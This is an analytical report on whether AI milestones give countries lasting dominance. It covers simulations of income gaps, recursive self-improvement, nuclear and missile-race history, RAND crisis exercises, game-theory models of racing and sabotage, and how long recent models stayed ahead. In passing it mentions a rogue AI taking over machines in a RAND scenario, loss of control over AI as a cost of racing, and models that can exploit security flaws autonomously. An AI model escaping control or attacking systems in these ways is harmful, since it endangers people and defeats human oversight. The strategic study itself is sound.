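- **Technology:** λx·x + β·z
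- **Deployment:** ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- **Hardware:** μ·y + λh·h

If the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, it learns only from what it can run, so h replaces z in the technology equation. The income gap is x + z when investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, and it widens more slowly when investment lags.

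| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 |
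| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

When λx is negative, imitation closes the technology gap. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves every five years. When λx is positive, recursive self-improvement widens the gap because the leader's better AI helps it improve faster than its rival can copy.

A lead can also reinforce itself while λx is negative. A country that uses AI widely learns from doing so, which improves its AI and encourages further use. If hardware is plentiful, this loop outweighs the effect of imitation whenever β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. If hardware is scarce, the leader can buy more hardware with its extra income, which lets it run more AI, learn more, and earn more.

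The condition is easy to meet, but the resulting gap may grow very slowly. If λx is −0.14, λz is −0.20, and β and ρ are both 0.2, then β × ρ (0.04) exceeds λx × λz (0.028). The gap therefore widens, but its logarithm takes more than 20 years to double.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameters drawn at random from set ranges and a head start for the leader of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the lead was technically self-reinforcing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

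With quick investment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent, but made almost no difference to the share in which the gap closed. This is because a longer lead makes the initial gap bigger, but in the equations the size of a gap never affects whether it grows or shrinks.

The results depend above all on the range for λx. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have assumed that the technology gap is self-reinforcing. Sytsma reports that 1,942 of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, or about 78 per cent, compared with only 82 of the other runs, or about 5 per cent. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how likely dominance is.

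Sytsma's sensitivity tests don't settle the matter. Changing the threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold, or capital's share of income from 30 to 10 per cent, changes the results by about a percentage point or less, but restricting λx to negative values would change them far more.

The upper limit of that range is also questionable. It comes from an estimate that AI might make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would affect the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain after imitation. Multiplying these by the current pace of software progress gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53 a year, which Sytsma rounds to 0.5. But 0.53 is a constant speed at which the gap widens, whereas λx is multiplied by the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, and at larger gaps a λx of 0.5 overstates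 the leader's speed.

The model also has no ceiling on growth. If the leader starts 28 per cent ahead in technology and λx is 0.3, its technology is about 150 times as good as its rival's after ten years, even without the other loops. After 20 years the ratio has 44 digits. Sytsma notes that if imitation became stronger as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

The study also tests what a follower could do once the leader's income is five times its own. The most effective response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips, hampers its infrastructure and slows its research. In its strongest form, it prevented 93 per cent of the hundredfold gaps that arose when λx was not positive, but only 12 per cent of those that arose when it was. Much of that difference comes from the study's set-up. The policy reduces λx by at most 0.06, and λx can be as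 high as 0.5, so a positive value usually stays positive. Acting earlier helped more, preventing about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that arose with a positive λx.

### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

Nobody has measured λx. The nearest evidence concerns how much AI speeds up the research that improves AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this speedup would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same.

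Automating research would not be enough. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, a fully automated laboratory can still slow down. In their model, progress accelerates only if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research:** the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. (A more efficient algorithm needs less computing to reach the same capability.) Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
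- **The effect of efficiency on capability:** about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research:** the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the index.

The last number must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that it has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so AI's help offsets roughly 60 per cent of the slowdown caused by ideas getting harder to find. Progress can still be very fast, but only because companies keep adding researchers and chips.

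The 15 per cent threshold itself is uncertain. The paper cites several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and substituting them into the same formula changes the answer:

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

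Under the highest estimate, 9 per cent is already above the threshold. That row could be misleading because the calculation assumes research effort is still only tripling each year. Faster growth in effort would imply a lower return to research, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), which tests advanced AI systems, call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

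An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computation by 45 per cent, and no further improvement to it could reduce the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Shortages of data, or of chips for experiments, could also end an acceleration.

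AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work, because code is easy to test, while the results of running a hospital or a factory are slow to appear and hard to judge. In that case, a country could gain a widening lead in AI research but only a modest one in income. This would weaken Davidson's argument, though the narrow skills might still be useful in a cyberattack.

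Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the figures on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk.

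The index measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time and AI reduced that time to zero, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before. AI also helps with most of the other work, so the true effect could be larger, but Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

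The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over a working year. Cunningham and colleagues cite reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in one survey of technical workers and about 4 times at Anthropic. But heavy users may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a company can spend more on AI without making more discoveries.

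All this suggests that the feedback is getting stronger and has probably not yet passed the threshold. But a change in the pace of progress may not give much warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. Once this ratio exceeds 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. The first few cycles may still look ordinary, especially if each takes months, and progress can be rapid even while the ratio is below 1.

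Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not give one developer a growing lead, measured in time. If companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees, they could accelerate together. λx is positive only if the leader's improvements help the leader more than they help its rivals. A developer might achieve this by keeping its best system for internal research, but it would give up revenue that pays for its chips.

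### When everyone reaches the milestone earlier

A milestone could also come earlier for everyone and leave the gaps between countries unchanged. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a way to think about what that would be worth. He draws a curve of how valuable humanity's situation is at each moment and takes the area under it as the value of the whole future. An "advancement" brings all later progress forward by a fixed period, such as a year. A "speed-up" makes progress permanently faster, so the time gained keeps increasing. (His "gains" and "enhancements" make the curve higher without changing its timing.)

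Whether either is good depends on what ends the curve. Suppose humanity's situation is worth 1 in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on up to 100 in the hundredth, after which humanity dies out. The table compares two causes of extinction. In one, an outside event such as an asteroid strikes after year 100. In the other, humanity destroys itself when its technology reaches the level it would otherwise have reached in year 100.

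| | Total value if the date of the end is fixed | Total value if progress causes the end |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| All progress one year earlier | 5,150 | 5,049 |
| Progress twice as fast from the start | 10,000 | 2,500 |

If humanity's end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a poor year at the beginning with a very good one at the end. If progress causes the end, advancing it by a year removes a year. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that people know too little about which case is closer to the truth to assume that faster progress is good in the long run. He suggests trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others.

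If an AI milestone came a year early, other developments would probably not all come early too. Suppose governments need until the middle of 2031 to agree on inspections of one another's data centres. If AGI arrives in 2032, inspectors are already at work, but if it arrives at the start of 2031, each government has to decide what to do without knowing what its rivals have built. The earlier arrival could then have lasting effects, even though every country reached AGI a year sooner and none gained a longer lead.

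## Exercises and game theory: what leaders do when they expect a decisive milestone

A milestone can change strategic outcomes before anyone reaches it, because leaders act on what they expect it to do. A government that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance might start a crash programme, cut off a rival's chip supply or attack its data centres. Those actions would have effects even if AGI proved less useful than expected or never arrived.

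To judge these effects, one has to ask what would have happened if the capability had come two years later, and also what would have happened if leaders had expected less from it or had known that their rival was far from achieving it.

### Two races against rivals who were not racing

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Germany in 1933, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt, and in October 1941 Roosevelt approved the work that became the Manhattan Project.

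In June 1942 Germany decided against a full atomic bomb programme. German experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans did not know this, and their project kept growing. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German programme to deter, and he left Los Alamos. No other scientist resigned for that reason, and most stayed after Germany surrendered. The United States used the bombs on Japan, which had no serious bomb programme either.

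The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1941, but it probably made nuclear weapons arrive sooner. In peacetime, spending so much on an untested idea would have been much harder to justify, so the first bomb might have come years later. The Soviet bomb would probably have come later too, since it copied the American design. A delay until after Stalin's death in March 1953 might have given international control a better chance.

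The second mistaken race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A month later the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. The air force and the CIA came to expect several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

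Satellite photographs ended the "missile gap" scare in 1961. That September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled the true figure as four missiles at one site, when the United States had about 40. Kennedy had already sped up missile production, and the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the gap was in its favour. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones.

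The belief in a missile gap probably had less effect than the fear of a German bomb. The United States had been working hard on intercontinental missiles since the mid-1950s, so it would have built them anyway, but probably more slowly and in smaller numbers.

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake in the 1970s. Partly because it assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although the United States had given up its own. These cases show that a country can start racing a rival that is not competing, and may continue after learning the truth. They do not show that fears of a rival's progress are usually exaggerated, since General Groves underestimated Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb.

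### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has used its Day After AGI exercises to study how American leaders might respond to an AGI crisis. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 participants play the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. An expert briefs the group on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. The participants, who have not prepared, discuss what to recommend to the president. The crisis then takes an unexpected turn, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record the discussions, and RAND analysts compare the notes from different groups.

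*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. Participants first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant losing some of the US lead. Participants could not quickly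 judge whether the advantage would last, and they wanted the government to be able to do so.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the response participants wanted depended even more clearly on who they believed was responsible for an attack. In the first turn, an unidentified attacker takes over vehicles, drones and other machines, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to stop it from spreading, and they did not think the United States could do both.

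These results do not show that expecting a first-mover advantage causes people to recommend aggression. RAND did not assign participants their beliefs, and those who already wanted to confront China might have been more inclined to believe in such an advantage. A better test would randomly assign groups to be told that China would match the American system in either three months or three years, then compare their recommendations.

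The participants may also differ from the people who would handle a real crisis. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. All 50 played advisers to the American president, so the exercise could not show how Chinese leaders would respond. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, but says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

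The problem remains when an exercise includes a rival, because someone still has to decide what each move leads to. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of another exercise, Intelligence Rising, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team's decision is some evidence of how people behave under pressure, but the higher odds only reflect what the people running the game believe.

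Not everyone in Washington expects a single decisive milestone, so the response to a real crisis could depend on who is advising the president at the time. FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting, including two members of Congress and several security experts, broadly agreed that the risks come from AI's growing abilities and do not depend on a single milestone.

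### When racing becomes the best choice

Game theory can show how large a prize has to be before it makes racing worthwhile. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between developing AGI cautiously and racing, without knowing the other's choice. The country that gets there first receives a prize worth A, and the other receives one worth B. If both make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. If only one races, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either country races, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

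Suppose second place is worth 20, the shared cost is 10, and a cautious country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that races. The table shows a country's expected payoff for two sizes of prize. The game is the same from the rival's side.

| Winner's prize | Country's choice | Payoff if the rival is cautious | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Caution | 30 | 15 |
| 40 | Race | 25 | 20 |
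| 100 | Caution | 60 | 30 |
| 100 | Race | 70 | 50 |

For example, a country that races alone for a prize of 100 can expect 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − 10 = 70.

When the prize is 40, each country does best by copying the other, so if both are cautious or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone. In this coordination game, both countries prefer mutual caution, but each has to trust the other to choose it.

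When the prize is 100, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With these numbers, that happens once the prize exceeds 60.

Well before that point, doubt about a rival's restraint can be enough to justify racing. With a prize of 40, a country should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to race. With a prize of 50, a 25 per cent chance is enough, and with a prize of 60, any chance is enough.

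Leaders in this model act on what they believe the prize is worth. If both governments think it is worth 100 when it is really worth 40, they both race and get 20 each, when caution would have given them 30. Leaders can also misjudge the chance that a rival is racing, as the United States did with the German bomb and the missile gap. In this model, either mistake can start a race.

In the model, two racing countries create no more danger than one. If the second racer added another 10 to the shared loss, caution would be the better response to a racing rival when the prize was 40 (15 to 10), but racing would still be better when the prize was 100 (40 to 30).

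Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion by studying a race that has already started. In that race, second place is worth almost nothing, and a catastrophe would ruin the leader and the follower equally. The loss therefore cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with waiting, so even an enormous danger does not slow the race. The same is true in the right-hand column of the table, where raising the shared loss from 10 to 1,000 would reduce both payoffs equally and leave racing with the higher payoff.

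This result depends on the assumption that one developer's caution does not make a catastrophe less likely. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, part of the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out. Tan also argues that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But a disaster could convince leaders that the winner could not control its own AI, which would make winning less attractive.

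Tan suggests making developers liable for damage and requiring the winner to share the prize. In the example above, if the winner gave the loser more than 20 of its 100, mutual caution would be stable again.

### If the choice comes up every year

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries can change their plans as AI develops. Suppose both countries agree to be cautious, but both will race from then on if either breaks the agreement. The prize is 100. Until AGI arrives, each country earns 5 a year if both are cautious and 3 if both race. A country that breaks the agreement earns 8 that year.

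If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, keeping the agreement is worth 105 and breaking it is worth 83.5. If the chance is 50 per cent, keeping it is worth 65 and breaking it 65.5, so a country does slightly better by cheating. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse once leaders believe it is close, even if they are wrong. The agreement also works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

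### Sabotage as an equilibrium

Countries can also slow their rivals down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a game where cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose AI adds 10 points to each of two countries' economies, and sabotage takes 1 point from the attacker and 4 from the victim. A country that cares only about its own growth has no reason to attack. But suppose each country also gains half a point of satisfaction for every point it is ahead, and loses half a point for every point it is behind. If neither attacks, each gets 10. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 10.5 and the victim 4.5. If both attack, each gets 5. Each country does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both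 attack and end up with 5 instead of 10.

If each point of lead were worth only a quarter of a point, neither country would attack. The outcome therefore depends on how much leaders care about being ahead, and expecting a decisive milestone gives them reason to care more.

Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons," repeated interactions, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes competition more intense and the situation less stable. Cooperation to prevent the spread of AGI becomes possible when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation, and AI that does not do what its developers intended.

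Repeated play makes things worse in Root's model, but Abraham and colleagues find that it can help. It supports cooperation when a country that cheats can expect to suffer for it later, but a country that expected to have wonder weapons by then would have less to fear.

### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If any state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project.

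According to Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, the proposed responses start with spying and covert interference in AI training. They escalate to open cyberattacks on power grids or cooling systems and, in extreme cases, the physical destruction of data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already approaching this situation, because AI projects depend on large, fragile facilities. Mutual assured AI malfunction has the practical attraction of not requiring rivals to trust one another or agree on a treaty.

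The payoff table helps explain why sabotage may be a weak deterrent. With a prize of 100, a country that races alone gets 70, and two cautious countries get 60 each. Suppose sabotage stops the racer half the time and returns both countries to 60. Racing is then worth 65 on average, which is still more than the 60 from caution. To deter the racer, successful sabotage would have to leave it with less than 50, perhaps by destroying a lot of expensive chips. If sabotage worked 90 per cent of the time, leaving the racer with less than about 59 would be enough.

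*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM lacks this certainty. A country that launches a nuclear attack can expect devastating retaliation, but a country that races to AGI risks only the failure of its project, which may encourage it to try. Maginative adds that AI is software that can be spread across many places, so the threat is harder to enforce than one against a nuclear arsenal.

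Covert sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. If a country thinks its training run failed because of a software bug, it will fix the bug and try again. Open attacks are a clearer warning but are more likely to start a war.

The attacker also has to know when to act, but advanced AI projects are much harder to identify from outside than missile silos. Leaders who expected a rival to gain permanent dominance within months might not wait for good evidence, and a mistake like the missile gap could then lead them to attack a project that posed no threat.

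Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that speeding up AGI development could make the rivalry more stable. Her argument makes most sense if the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when nobody knows who is ahead or what the lead will be worth. The missile gap partly supports this view, because the fear faded when the facts became clear, although they became clear through satellites rather than faster missile production. Better intelligence about AI projects might shorten the period of uncertainty without the risks of a faster race.

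### Making second place survivable

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be better able to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI. In nuclear strategy, a country "rides out" an attack if it can absorb it and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient, and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They do not aim to win the race or slow AI progress.

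In the payoff model, this means raising the value of second place. With a prize of 100, racing stops being the best choice against a cautious rival once the value of second place rises from 20 to more than 60. The United States could start on this without China's agreement. A resilient America would also be harder to dominate, which would reduce the prize for China and give China less reason to race.

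Resilience works only if defences can keep up with whatever AGI makes possible, and planners can't test defences against weapons that don't exist yet. Resilience is most useful if an AI lead would bring a serious but limited advantage. If the lead would allow a disarming strike, stronger data centres would not help much.

Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. If China could no longer sabotage American data centres, the United States could race without interruption. Chinese leaders might therefore see American resilience as preparation for the race that Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid, much as nuclear powers worry when a rival builds missile defences.

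## What the AI milestones of 2025 and 2026 changed

Since the start of 2025, three AI systems have led people to say that the balance of power was shifting. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best American models in January 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a large jump in cyber capability in April 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and said it probably marked the arrival of AGI.

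These milestones are too recent for anyone to know their lasting effects, but we can already see how quickly rivals caught up, who used the systems, and how governments and investors responded.

### How long the best model stays ahead

The research group Epoch AI tracks which model scores highest on its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, typically for about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

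Measuring leads model by model understates them, because companies often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, but the company led for 194 days in a row. The time rivals take to match a particular score is a more useful measure. On Epoch's figures, no rival matched OpenAI's o3 for 84 days after its release in April 2025, and no rival matched GPT-5 for 103 days. A company's lead in that period was therefore about three months.

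Epoch treats any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. It also can't rank models that companies keep private.

Another measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. This lag also roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to have a strictly higher score.

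The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI also calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

Other estimates cover different skills and dates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open models took to reach earlier top scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* is about recent restrictions on Chinese developers.

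| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, from 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | Open and closed models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |
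| Raschka | Best open model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The nine-month figure is partly a prediction. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in other Asian countries, and the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on such rentals. American developers are also trying to prevent distillation, training a model on another model's answers. If these measures work, the gap should widen, so the length of a lead depends on policy as well as on the quality of the researchers.

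### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, it was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let anyone download its model and published how it had trained it. DeepSeek said that the final training run of the model R1 was built on had cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and failed experiments.

R1 never led Epoch's index, where o1 stayed first until March 2025. An updated R1 scored about the same as o1 that May, five months after o1 had taken first place.

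Investors reacted as if the American lead had vanished. On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for one company in one day, because they thought good AI might need far fewer chips. Its share price was above its previous level by the summer.

Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot within days of R1's release, and Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices. The US government stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and later permitted some sales of a better one. It had been restricting chip exports since 2022, so R1 probably had little to do with these changes.

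R1 also gave its users little new power. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. The paper contrasts R1 with the Chinese models of mid-2026, which could do many of the coding tasks that American companies charge for.

Like Bell's telephone, R1 had close competitors, so a similar model would probably have appeared very soon without it. On the day R1 came out, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model that it compared with o1, though it did not release the weights. Alibaba released an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, 44 days later. Alibaba may have learned from R1, but it had already published a preview of its model in November 2024.

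The most lasting effect of DeepSeek's R1 may be on what Americans believe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks many people are still in the "DeepSeek shock" and suspect China of having some hidden advantage, even though tests keep showing its models months behind. If she is right, R1 had a similar effect to Sputnik, which made Americans expect a missile gap that did not exist.

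### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen since it began testing in 2023. Both came out in April 2026, Mythos Preview first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before others found them.

According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI released it on 23 April, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was at most about three weeks. Completing the same exercise does not prove that two models are equally skilled, but AISI concluded that the improvement was not limited to one company's models.

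The lead over open models lasted much longer. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quoted an AISI official who put open models five to seven months behind. If open models had followed their usual lag of four to seven months, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November.

Open models seem to have missed that date. The Decoder reported that British and American testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat other open models on cyber tasks but trailed far behind the leading American models. In November, Tom's Hardware still described Chinese models as disappointing, especially in cybersecurity. This may be because closed models refuse many dangerous requests, which leaves rivals less to copy through distillation. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would repeat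 these jumps.

Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview probably gained the most from it. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded military system. There is no public evidence that Mythos Preview changed the military balance, but a government that had used it successfully would have good reason to keep quiet, as Britain did about Ultra.

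Financial regulators began asking for more information about advanced models. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government examines such models before their release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, says this was "seemingly in reaction" to the models' cyber risks. If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 would have raised the same worry within weeks. The order might have come slightly later, but it probably still would have come.

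### GPT-6 Astra

Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the Astra press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The test results were impressive but depended on the testing setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got that result with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which the foundation uses to compare companies fairly.

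Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model with this rating can, given the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

How long Astra stayed ahead depends on the test. It never held the lead alone on the combined index that the research firm Artificial Analysis publishes. Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 7 September 2026, although Fable had come out two days before Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed both later that month.

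OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, suggest a longer lead. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI said in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above the original Astra and 5.5 above Anthropic's Fable 5.2. That would put Fable 5.2 just behind the original Astra more than two months after that model's launch. The comparison is imperfect because Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

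The capability quickly became cheaper. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that both models released on 17 November reached the Critical level for cyber risk. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a fifth of the original Astra's price per unit of text. OpenAI therefore moved a Critical capability from its most expensive model to an everyday one in 11 weeks. Customers can't use it freely, because OpenAI filters and monitors dangerous requests.

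GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for speeding up AI development. This is closer to the milestone Aschenbrenner's argument relies on, but the rating does not mean that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration.

By December no government had gained obvious military or political dominance from Astra. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect both this and the disagreement over whether AGI had arrived. But three months is a short time, and people who expect a decisive milestone could reasonably reply that Astra was not that milestone.

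### Why similar scores do not mean similar power

A test measures whether a model can do something, but gives little information about the resources its developer used. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out almost six months later and scored 148.2 on the index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a later developer can nearly match an earlier model with far less computing.

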